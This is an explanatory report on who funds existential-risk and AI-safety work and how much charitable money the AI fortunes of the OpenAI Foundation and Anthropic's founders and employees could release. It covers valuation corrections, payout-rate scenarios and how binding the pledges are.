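# Philanthropy from Technology Founders and the Public Scrutiny of Donors to Existential-Risk Causes

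## Who funds work on existential risk, and where does the money come from?

Existential-risk philanthropy is private giving that aims to prevent human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could never recover. For most of its history, it has depended on a handful of people who made their money in technology, including a co-founder of Facebook, an early Skype engineer and two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs. A newer group of donors, whose wealth comes from artificial intelligence, consists of the OpenAI Foundation, the founders and employees of Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), and a fund that Anthropic announced in October 2026. On paper, they hold or have promised far more than the earlier donors ever gave. It is uncertain how much of this money will go to existential risk, because their announcements leave the choice of causes largely open.

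An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would qualify, but a war that killed millions and left civilisation able to rebuild would not. AI safety is research and policy work meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, distinguish it from AI ethics, a neighbouring field that concentrates on bias, transparency and the power of those who deploy the systems. They concede that the distinction is rough, since people in both fields worry about misinformation, privacy and lost jobs.

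Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. It took off in the 2010s with a focus on causes like malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, as Scribner (2026) recounts in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. AI safety became a major concern later, particularly among "longtermists", who hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. The movement only partly overlaps with AI safety, since many effective altruists give only to global health and many people who work on AI safety have no tie to the movement.

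### From shares to a grant

Very little of this money starts out as cash. A founder owns a stake in a company, and the stake's value rises and falls with the company's valuation. To give it away, the founder can sell shares and donate the proceeds, or donate the shares themselves, which in the United States usually avoids the capital gains tax on a sale. Either may have to wait for liquidity, the point at which holders can sell their shares for cash. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, but many of its employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

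The shares or the proceeds then go into a giving vehicle, of which four kinds matter here:

- A private foundation is a charity that one donor or family usually funds; US law obliges it to pay out a minimum each year and to report its grants publicly.
- A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity: the gift is irrevocable, and the donor then advises which charities receive it and when.
- A philanthropic LLC is a company that its owner uses for giving, and it may make grants, invest or spend on politics with few disclosure duties.
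- A 501(c)(4) is a US non-profit that may lobby and take some part in elections, and it need not publish its donors' names.

A grantmaker decides who receives the money held in a funding vehicle. The grantmaker may be the donor's own staff or a separate organisation serving several donors.

The fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, for years the largest funders of AI safety, began with Moskovitz's shares in Facebook, which he co-founded. In 2011 the couple launched a foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, as Tuna explained in an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that the couple co-founded and Tuna chairs, investigates and recommends grants for it. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI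 systems under control, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Some of Redwood's funding may therefore have originated in Facebook shares.

The couple were also early investors in Anthropic. Pollard reports that a spokesperson told The New York Times the couple had transferred their shares in 2025, without selling them first, to a non-profit they have not named, to avoid profiting personally.

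### The earlier donors

The first organisations in the field had small budgets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, was among the first to study extinction risk from AI. Campos and Schiff identify the investor Peter Thiel as its lead donor. Donations grew larger in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded to reduce risks from advanced AI.

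Moskovitz and Tuna entered the field in the same year. Their grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities in global health. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to signal that it now works for many donors. Coefficient Giving reports more than $8 billion in grants since 2014 across all causes, including money from other donors. The couple had given more than $5 billion through Good Ventures when Tuna spoke to Stanford PACS in 2026, and other donors supplied over $200 million of what Coefficient directed in 2025.

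AI safety was a modest part of this for a long time. By Campos and Schiff's count, Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million to reduce AI risk by 2023. Coefficient Giving then committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, more than the total up to 2023. In August 2026 alone it committed another $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the scientist Geoffrey Irving that researches alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend).

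Early grants were often far smaller. In 2019 the grantmaker gave $250,000 to a side project of some Stanford students who wanted a summer programme for future safety researchers. The project became MATS, which trains around 100 people per cohort and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). This self-reported figure does not show how many alumni would have entered the field anyway, but the grant does show why an early donor can shape a small profession with little money.

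Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has been the steadiest of the other large donors. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019 and funds organisations concerned with humanity's long-term survival. By his own account, his donations funded about $51 million of grants in 2024.

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a holding of Shiba Inu. The makers of this joke cryptocurrency had sent him a large part of the supply without his asking. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million, more than sixty times what Musk had given it six years earlier. The gift turned a small non-profit into one of the richest organisations in the field.

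Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly the most ambitious of these donors. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had committed about $132 million by the end of June. The fund closed when FTX collapsed that November. Bankman-Fried, by then the best-known backer of effective altruism, later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

### The new pools

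OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a non-profit. When it restructured in October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and received a 26% stake in it, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). At the end of 2025 the foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), making it the largest charity in the United States by assets. This wealth comes from the company's origins as a non-profit rather than from a founder's donation. The foundation's initial programmes include one on life sciences and curing diseases and another on "AI resilience", which it defines as technical work on both the benefits and the risks of AI. Existential risk is only part of the second programme. In the eight months to early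 December 2026 the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Anthropic accounts for the other three pools. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which is worth about $112 billion at the stock-market listing price, by Pollard's figures. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, recalls that he and Dario Amodei were already discussing which charitable causes could do the most good when they were doctoral students sharing a car.

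Anthropic's 5,300 employees are also potential donors, but each will decide alone, so nobody can list their plans. The company encourages them to give by matching gifts of equity with its own shares, and it works with providers of donor-advised funds.

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, an LLC it wholly owns. The commitment is subject to stockholder approval, and Anthropic may commit more as its value rises. The fund appears to be meant for causes other than AI safety. Anthropic lists safety research among the things it does inside the company, because that work also has commercial value. For the fund, it suggests large donations to traditional non-profits or direct payments to particular populations, and its one worked example is help for workers whom AI may displace.

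### What else these donors pay for

The same caution applies to nearly everyone named so far. Coefficient Giving directed a little over $1 billion in 2025, so the $351 million for AI safety was roughly a third of its giving (though the two totals may count grants differently). Much of the rest went to causes unrelated to extinction. Coefficient Giving (2025) lists achievements including late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine, campaigns to allow more house-building in New York and California, and corporate pledges that improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion.

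Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health, and that she gradually came to see AI safety as urgent as the technology advanced and colleagues she trusted argued for it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, describes a similar change of mind in his annual letter. Both accounts are self-reported, but they are some evidence that the donors did not start with a fixed belief in AI catastrophe and then look for ways to spread it.

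The new donors may support an even wider range of causes. According to Pollard, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. The same article reports that Wild Animal Initiative, an animal-welfare charity, is in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees, and that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is building up its supply of mobile phones in case donations surge.

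Not all of these people call themselves effective altruists. Many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had close ties to the movement, but neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified with it, Scribner writes. Musk and Thiel gave before the movement had much influence in the field. The label fits Bankman-Fried, who vocally embraced it, far better than it fits the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

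### Earlier fortunes

Rich industrialists funded philanthropy before technology founders did. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, wrote in 1889 that "the man who dies thus rich dies disgraced", and by his death he had given away about $350 million, most of his fortune. John D. Rockefeller's oil money built universities and paid for medical research. Both men set up permanent, professionally staffed institutions to address the root causes of social problems.

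Donors who made their fortunes in computing in the late twentieth century relied more on data and tolerated more risk than earlier philanthropists, with the Gates Foundation as the chief example. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett pledged most of his wealth to charity and directed the larger part to that foundation instead of starting his own. Moskovitz and Tuna have a somewhat similar arrangement, in which they supply the money and a separate organisation finds the grants. They also signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of one's wealth, which Buffett and the Gateses launched in 2010.

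Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, sees reason to think the AI wave will differ from these. He told Pollard that AI wealth carries a sense of "extreme peril" together with "really transformative promise", which should push its owners to give sooner. A donor who expects the next few years to be decisive has little reason to set up a trust meant to outlast the century. But Soskis also observes that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Coefficient Giving estimates that three in four of the richest billionaires in the United States have so far given away less than 5% of their fortunes.

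The peril Soskis mentions also sets this wave of donors apart from Carnegie, whose libraries were not a remedy for the dangers of steel. Several of the new donors own shares in the companies building the technology that AI safety researchers study, so when they fund those researchers, they pay for scrutiny of the source of their own wealth.

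## How much charitable money could AI fortunes release, and how much could reach AI safety?

Any estimate of how much charitable money AI fortunes could provide has to start with the value of OpenAI and Anthropic. The most widely quoted estimate is in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, an essay published in May 2026 by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff counted about $370 billion of charitable assets, enough for $37 billion of giving a year. At early December share prices, the same assets are worth about $466 billion.

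It is much less certain how much of this the owners will give away each year. The amount that will go to AI safety is even less certain, because most of the new donors have not said which causes they will support. In the only published model that estimates this amount, the field could be offered almost $7 billion a year from 2028 but could at first spend less than $1 billion of it effectively.

### Ransohoff's sum

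Ransohoff adds up three pools of money:

- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. At a company value of $850 billion, that is about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders own 13% of Anthropic between them and have promised to give away 80% of that. At a company value of $900 billion, the promise is worth about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees account for about $60 billion.

The $370 billion total consists of assets, most of which nobody can spend yet. Ransohoff estimates yearly giving by applying a payout rate, the share of a charitable pool that its owners give away in a year. At a rate of 10%, the owners would give away $37 billion a year.

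Reaching the top of Ransohoff's range, about $100 billion a year, would require both companies to double in value and donors to pay out 15% of the pool each year instead of 10%. The pool would then be $740 billion, and yearly giving would be $111 billion. Doubling the valuations alone would bring yearly giving to $74 billion, and raising the payout rate alone would bring it to about $55 billion.

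Americans gave about $617 billion to charity in 2025, so $37 billion would add 6% to the total and $100 billion would add 16%. In a public discussion last July, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said that $40 billion a year is roughly five times what the Gates Foundation spends and about the size of the US government's 2025 cuts to foreign aid. Berger accepted Ransohoff's figures as orders of magnitude but cautioned that they depend on "two specific and potentially volatile companies", which makes the range of possible outcomes much wider than one would infer from a single number.

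### What is the OpenAI Foundation's stake worth?

Press estimates of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth range from $130 billion to $220 billion, mostly because they use valuations from different dates. The headline figure in January 2026 was $130 billion, as in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). That implies the company was worth $500 billion if the foundation owned 26% of it. The foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025 gives $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in shares it already owned and $26.8 billion in rights to receive more, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Ransohoff's $220 billion figure uses a later, higher price for the company and excludes the rights.

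Multiplying 26% by $850 billion gives about $220 billion, which is a fair estimate at that price because two corrections nearly cancel out. When a company sells new shares, its value rises by the cash raised but each existing owner's percentage shrinks, so a percentage from before the sale should be multiplied by the value from before the sale. The 26% dates from October 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put OpenAI's last valuation at $730 billion, in a comparison with Anthropic's value before new capital, and the $850 billion appears to be the same valuation with the new money included. Using $730 billion lowers the estimate to $190 billion. Adding the foundation's rights to further shares, worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, raises it to about $217 billion.

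OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a higher valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion. But OpenAI first sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, lowered its target after investors showed less interest than it expected, and had not completed the round by 1 December. A valuation that investors have not yet accepted is weak evidence of what the company is worth, so the recalculation below keeps the $220 billion.

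### The founders own less of a more valuable company

The co-founders' pledge was worth $112 billion when Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion. If that is 80% of what they own, they own $140 billion, or 9.3% of the company. Ransohoff's 13% is therefore much too high.

Anthropic's filing for the listing confirms the lower figure. Each of the seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), or roughly 1.69 billion together. At the listing price of $83 a share, 80% of that holding is worth $112 billion. The founders owned only about 10% of the company even before the new shares sold in the listing diluted them slightly. With a 10% stake, Ransohoff's valuation of $900 billion would have given $72 billion for this line instead of $90 billion.

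The error has mattered less because the company's value rose by two-thirds between the essay and the listing. Other published figures for the same pledge differ so much because they use different valuations. In *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) calculated $79.4 billion in late October, using the same number of shares at the last price private investors had paid, about $59 a share.

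### The employees

The $60 billion figure for employees has the weakest support of the three, because Ransohoff took it from an estimate on a wiki. Anthropic had not yet published its filing, and nobody outside the company could count the shares employees had pledged.

A later estimate by the technology site TechCrunch uses better information. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock and that Anthropic would add roughly $53 billion by matching their gifts, both valued at $95 a share. The total is $76 billion, or 800 million shares. At the private price of $59, those shares would have been worth $47 billion, so Ransohoff's figure was probably somewhat high in May, though the shares' value has since risen above it.

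Most of this line is the company's match, which helps explain why estimates of the total vary so widely. In July, another modeller, Pierre Chuzeville, allowed only $10.9 billion for employees and called the figure conservative. Without the match, the pledged shares in TechCrunch's estimate would have been worth about $14 billion at the private price, not far from Chuzeville's figure.

### The total at current prices

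Anthropic's shares stood at $114.44 on the morning of 4 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a market report from a Chinese business newspaper. The table applies that price to the share counts above and adds the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which did not exist when Ransohoff wrote. The fund has 846.8 million shares and has its own line because it belongs to the company and will probably not pay for AI safety.

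| Charitable pool, in $ billion | Ransohoff, May 2026 | At 4 December prices | After a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 220 | 110 |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | 90 | 155 | 77 |
| Anthropic employees, with the company's match | 60 | 92 | 46 |
| Total of these three | 370 | 466 | 233 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | not yet announced | 97 | 48 |
| Total with the fund | 370 | 563 | 282 |
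| One year's giving at a 10% payout | 37 | 56 | 28 |

(Rounding puts some totals out by one. If OpenAI does find buyers at $1.25 trillion, the two December totals rise by about $105 billion.)

These totals can go out of date within a day. The three Anthropic lines add up to almost exactly 3 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their combined value by about $3 billion. In the last full week of November the price fell as low as $73.85, below the listing price, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December it reached $124.17, then fell almost $10 the same morning. From that low to that high, the value of the Anthropic lines rose from about $221 billion to about $372 billion in less than two weeks. The increase is four times the yearly giving that Ransohoff expected from all the donors together.

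Share prices could also fall by 50% without a catastrophe. That would bring Anthropic's shares to about $57, close to what private investors paid earlier in the year, and OpenAI's value to $425 billion, somewhat below where it was at the start of 2026. The two companies sell similar products to similar customers and depend on the same supply of chips and investors' money, so bad news for one would probably hurt the other. A charity that counts on gifts from both groups of donors is therefore less diversified than it may appear. Even so, half of the December total would support $28 billion of giving a year at a 10% payout, more than three times what the Gates Foundation spends.

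### Would donors really give away 10% a year?

The payout rate affects the estimate more than any of the corrections so far. On the December total of $466 billion, which excludes the company's fund, donors would give $47 billion a year at a 10% rate, $23 billion at 5%, and $7 billion at 1.5%.

The lowest of these rates comes from Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who has written critically about large-scale philanthropy and who debated Berger at the Asterisk event. Reich observed that rich people have tended to give 1% or 1.5% of their wealth a year, even when campaigners publicly pressed them to give more during earlier waves of new wealth. He was comparing this with Ransohoff's figure, which is slightly different because it measures giving as a share of money meant for charity rather than of a person's whole wealth.

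Reich's comparison fits the founders more naturally, though, because they still own the shares they have pledged. Their whole holding is worth about $193 billion at December prices. If they gave 1.5% of it a year, as other rich people do, charities would receive about $2.9 billion. If they instead gave 10% of the pledged part, charities would receive $15.5 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation has a short grantmaking record. It awarded about $41 million in 2025, but it started that year with only $14 million and didn't receive its stake until October, so that total is a poor guide to its future giving. Associated Press (2026) reported that in March 2026 the foundation announced a plan to give at least $1 billion and appointed people to run its main programmes. It recently approved $1 billion of grants in eight months, a rate of $1.5 billion a year, or 0.7% of a $220 billion stake. To reach Ransohoff's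 10%, it would have to approve about fifteen times as much.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving may well speed up once OpenAI goes public and the foundation can sell shares more easily. Berger suspects that the foundation will eventually become a private foundation legally, which would require it to pay out at least 5% a year, about $11 billion at present values. Until then, it has no required minimum payout.

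Many employees will give through donor-advised funds, where the evidence on payouts is more encouraging. Berger's impression is that these accounts pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average. Reich accepted that the industry reports about 15% to 20%, but the firms that run the accounts do not publish figures for individual accounts. A high average can include some donors who empty their accounts quickly and others who leave the money untouched for decades.

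Some arguments also favor a rate above 10%. Soskis expected AI's dangers and promise to make people newly rich from it give sooner. Reich added that if AI brings great abundance within ten or twenty years, there might be fewer problems left to solve with money saved for 2050. Berger thought a yearly rate of around 10% "not a crazy assumption". But nobody has yet seen how this group of donors behaves with large sums of cash, and the one institution that has begun giving at scale is well below that rate, so 10% looks optimistic for the next two or three years.

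### From all causes to AI safety

The money discussed so far could go to any cause. Pierre Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (July 2026) tries to estimate how much of it might reach AI safety in a strict sense. Chuzeville presents the result as a scenario model, not a forecast. It is most useful for seeing which assumptions matter.

The model works like a funnel. It starts from the donors' assets and then multiplies by a series of fractions:

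yearly funding for AI safety = assets × share the owners can sell × share they move into a giving vehicle × payout rate × share that goes to AI safety

In a hypothetical example, a donor owns $100 billion of stock, can sell half of it, and moves all of that half into a foundation. The foundation pays out 10% a year, or $5 billion, and a fifth of that, $1 billion, goes to AI safety. Halving any one of these fractions would halve the amount that reaches AI safety.

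The last step is to compare this funding with what the field's organisations and people could spend responsibly in that year. Any excess has to be held for later, paid out in stages, or spent on building new capacity.

Chuzeville starts with $221.5 billion for the OpenAI Foundation and $78.3 billion for Anthropic's founders. Employees' holdings count toward gross assets, but the yearly funding comes only from the first two pools. In the base case, AI safety receives $0.41 billion in 2027. Funding jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028, because the owners of both pools can start selling shares, and stays near that level until 2035. The field can use only $0.92 billion well in 2028, so about $20 billion goes unspent between 2028 and 2032, before capacity catches up in 2033.

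#### How plausible are the steps?

The date of the jump depends on when people can sell. Anthropic's founders must wait up to a year after the listing before they can sell all their shares, so they could make large gifts in 2028. OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, and a further postponement would delay the foundation's part of the jump. The jump is sudden partly because of how the model treats sales, and real donors would probably sell over several years.

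The assumption about how much of the giving goes to AI safety is harder to defend. In the base case, the founders supply $3.68 billion of the yearly funding, which is 4.7% of their pool. If they paid out 10% of the pool a year, almost half of their giving would have to go to AI safety. Even Coefficient Giving spends only about a third of its money on AI safety. The founders may care about it more than Coefficient's donors do, but they have not said so, and some may prefer to fund the research inside their own company.

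The OpenAI Foundation supplies the other $3.17 billion. That is twice the yearly rate at which it now approves grants for all causes, including medical research. The base case therefore requires the foundation to give much faster and to spend a good part of the new money on AI safety, which is only part of one of its programmes.

Chuzeville's estimate of the field's capacity may be too low. The model uses a figure of $220 million for total funding in 2025, but Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million that year. Part of the gap must arise because Coefficient's figure covers security and training as well as research, and part because one commitment often pays for several years of work. But if the field was already using $350 million a year and could manage the same fourfold increase by 2028, its capacity would be nearer $1.5 billion than $920 million.

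The year the field catches up depends on how fast it can grow. In the base case, its capacity to absorb money rises from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $14.86 billion in 2035, or almost 50% a year for seven years, which few professions have managed. If capacity grew by 25% a year instead, the field could not absorb $6.84 billion until 2037, and far more money would go unspent.

#### What the December prices change

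The founders' pledge is now worth about twice what Chuzeville assumed. With every other assumption unchanged, the founders' yearly contribution to AI safety would double, and the total on offer in 2028 would rise from $6.84 billion to more than $10 billion. If both companies lost half their value, the total would be about $5 billion. Each of these sums is several times what the field could use well that year, so for the first few years AI safety organisations have less reason to worry about share prices than charities in other fields do, provided that donors give at anything like the rates in the model.

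New donations might not exceed what the field can absorb. Suppose shares fall by half, donors give only 1.5% a year, and a tenth of those donations goes to AI safety. The field would then receive $0.35 billion a year in new money, no more than Coefficient Giving already provided in 2025, and could use all of it. If donors gave 5% a year instead, the field would receive about $1.2 billion, slightly more than its capacity in the base case. Whether it has too much or too little money in 2028 depends mainly on how quickly donors give and how many choose AI safety, which are personal decisions that can't be predicted from valuations.

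The same decisions would change who has the most influence over the field. Anthropic's founders provide 54% of the money in Chuzeville's base case and about 61% under more pessimistic assumptions. In the most favourable case, the OpenAI Foundation provides about 57%.

### Is there a shortage of places to send the money?

Ransohoff worries most that donors will have more money than good places to send it. In the essay, money passes from donors to grantmakers, who pool it and choose projects, and then to the founders of organisations that do the work. Ransohoff thinks there are far too few grantmakers and founders. The new money could pay for 100 organisations the size of GiveWell, or 5,000 the size of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank for science and innovation policy, and far fewer exist. Ransohoff calls for people with the talent and pace of technology companies to build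 new institutions, and doubts that traditional foundations and their staff can do the job.

A shortage of grantmakers is plausible. Coefficient Giving directed a little over $1 billion in 2025, and its CEO, Alexander Berger, estimates that it was about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation. Donors would need more than thirty organisations of Coefficient's size to give away $37 billion a year with equal care. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient as one of the two likely main channels for the new money, but Berger expects well under half of it to follow the advice of existing organisations like his.

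Reich thinks new donors will find this difficult. In his experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be highly effective, want to spend the money within their lifetimes, and do not want to employ a large staff. He thinks they can usually have two of the three. A donor with $10 billion and four employees can give the money away quickly, but will struggle to check where it goes. Although Reich is best known for criticising the power of big donors, he recommends that they give large sums to organisations that already pool money from several people, such as Coefficient Giving and Blue Meridian.

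Critics from established charities argue that there are plenty of places to send the money. $50 billion a year would pay for 200,000 grants of $250,000, and the United States has more than a million charities, most of them small. Food banks and shelters already have staff who know their work well, but they often lack money. The critics say donors overlook such organisations because they do not resemble start-ups. Feedbagel's *AI Wealth Could Generate $100 Billion in Annual Philanthropy* summarises a similar article, whose author blames the closed social circles of technology donors more than any lack of institutions. Countryman-Quiroz (2026), who runs a San Francisco-area charity that trains people for better jobs, and a co-author from the technology industry ask how much of the new wealth will reach the people who need it most.

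Berger takes a position between the two. He thinks building the equivalent of five Gates Foundations is a serious challenge, but philanthropists have already built one. He also sees a great deal of existing work that could appeal to the new donors, particularly employees giving as individuals. He does not think donors need to rethink all of philanthropy from first principles.

For causes such as global poverty, the critics have the stronger argument. GiveDirectly can grow simply by sending cash to more households. Reich suggested it as the default for donors who are unsure where to give and would otherwise leave their money in a donor-advised fund. The foreign-aid cuts of 2025 left a gap of about $40 billion a year in programmes that already had staff and methods, although some have since closed. Donors who still report a shortage of good options must mean that the available ones fall short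 of their standards. That can be a reasonable position, since some charities do far more good per dollar than others.

In AI safety, Ransohoff's account fits better. Few people can study whether an AI system is deceiving its developers, and a charity such as a food bank cannot use a grant for that work. Even MATS trains only about 100 people at a time. Governments compete for the same people, and Berger noted that the state AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to retain staff, according to The Next Web. A donor who offers higher salaries may move a researcher from a government institute to a charity without adding anyone to the field.

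Some spending needs fewer people. Safety researchers use a great deal of computing power, and larger budgets for it could let the same team run bigger experiments. Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution showed that grantmakers can give large sums quickly, and a field that can produce a few such organisations each year would soon exceed Chuzeville's figure for 2028. But it will take some years to learn whether Resolution uses the money well, and grantmakers will have to decide on many more grants of that size before then.

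The lag makes the timing of gifts important. If funding jumps in 2028, a grant made in 2027 to train researchers or help start a new organisation is worth more than the same grant two years later, when money is plentiful but experienced people are still scarce. Donors who can already sell their shares could do the most good by giving before the others. If donors wait until the field is ready and keep their charitable money in Anthropic or OpenAI shares, a bad year on the stock market could halve it before they make any grants.

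## Will the pledged money arrive?

Even if share prices hold, a promised gift can fail to reach a charity because the donor changes their mind, puts off the decision for decades or goes bankrupt. These risks depend mostly on who legally owns the shares today. At December prices, about 39% of the money in the AI-era pools already belongs to a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's founders have pledged another 28%, but they are free to withdraw the pledge.

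### Who owns the shares now?

The table runs from the firmest commitment to the weakest.

| Pool | Present owner of the shares | What could still stop or delay the money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | A charity | A fall in OpenAI's value, a late listing, slow grantmaking |
| Anthropic employees' gifts already in donor-advised funds | The charities that run the accounts | Donors who put off choosing recipients |
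| Anthropic employees' other pledged shares, and the match on them | The employees and the company | The ban on early sales, a fall in the price, employees who do not follow through |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | A subsidiary of Anthropic | A decision by Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | The founders | A change of mind, a fall in the price, the ban on early sales |

The OpenAI Foundation's stake is the most secure of these funds because no donor has to do anything more. A charity must use its assets for its charitable purposes, so nobody can take the shares back for private use. The foundation's rights to more shares are much less certain. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it said the foundation would receive significant extra equity only if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

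A gift to a donor-advised fund is nearly as firm because it is irrevocable, but no law sets a deadline for distributing the money. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has pledged $50 million through 2027 to such a fund at the San Francisco Foundation, to support Bay Area non-profits, and that the first $500,000 has gone to a food bank and three other local causes.

Charities already own some Anthropic stock. In two contracts that the company published with its listing documents, charities that hold its shares give Dario Amodei their votes permanently, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. It is less clear how firmly a pledge binds an employee who has not yet transferred the shares.

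When Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund on 18 October, the gift still needed stockholders' approval. Eight days later the company told regulators that it had contributed the shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the two documents and finds no mention of a stockholder vote in the later one. Where the shares went may matter more than whether stockholders approved the gift. Anthropic wholly owns the company that received them, and its board may donate, transfer or sell them. Until a charity or other outside recipient gets the shares, they remain within Anthropic's business.

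Anthropic may add up to 2% of its stock to the fund each time the share price rises by half, starting from the listing price of $83. The first threshold is $124.50, and on 4 December the shares came within 33 cents of it. But the shares must close above the threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, which cannot happen before April 2027, and even then the board can decline to add anything.

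The founders' pledge has no legal force, so no charity could sue them for the money. In its filing, Anthropic describes the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. A careful lawyer would insist on such wording even if all seven founders meant to give, because investors could sue over a promise the company had presented as certain. The wording is therefore weak evidence about the founders' intentions.

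There are better reasons to expect the founders to give. According to Anthropic, they made the pledge when they founded the company, long before they knew what it would cost them. That cost has since risen with the value of their stock. In January 2026, Forbes put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). At the early December price, each holds about $27.5 billion of stock. A founder who gave away 80% of it would keep $5.5 billion, more than Forbes's January estimate of the whole fortune.

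The founders also have less reason than most entrepreneurs to keep their shares. An entrepreneur who gives away stock usually gives up votes, and with them control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. A company that the founders set up owns this share, so they can give away most of their wealth without losing those votes.

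Dario Amodei has also tied the pledge to a public argument. In a January essay, he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and wrote that rich people have an obligation to help prevent it. Breaking the pledge after that would be embarrassing, but delaying it would be much less so, because the founders never set a deadline.

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, but some of the promises behind that figure are much more binding than others. By the share counts used earlier, the fund accounts for 5% of the company, the founders' pledge for about 8%, and the employees' gifts with the match for almost 5%. The total is about 18%, and the founders could legally withdraw their pledge, which makes up nearly half of it.

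### How Anthropic matches its employees' gifts

Anthropic's equity donation programme has made giving unusually attractive to employees. In 2022 the company's job advertisements offered three matching shares for every share an employee gave, on up to half of the employee's equity. A more recent advertisement, *Shape how AI meets the world*, offers a one-for-one match on up to a quarter. The plan documents the company filed for its listing confirm both rates, with the higher one going to longer-serving staff. People who pledged under the early terms have reportedly kept those terms.

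Under the early terms, if an employee gives $1 million of stock to the charitable account, the company adds $3 million, for a total of $4 million. Under the later terms, the company adds $1 million, for a total of $2 million.

The lower ceiling widens the gap between the early and later terms. Suppose two employees each have $10 million of equity and give as much as the company will match. The employee on the early terms gives $5 million and Anthropic adds $15 million, for a total of $20 million to charity. The employee on the later terms gives $2.5 million and Anthropic adds the same amount, for a total of $5 million.

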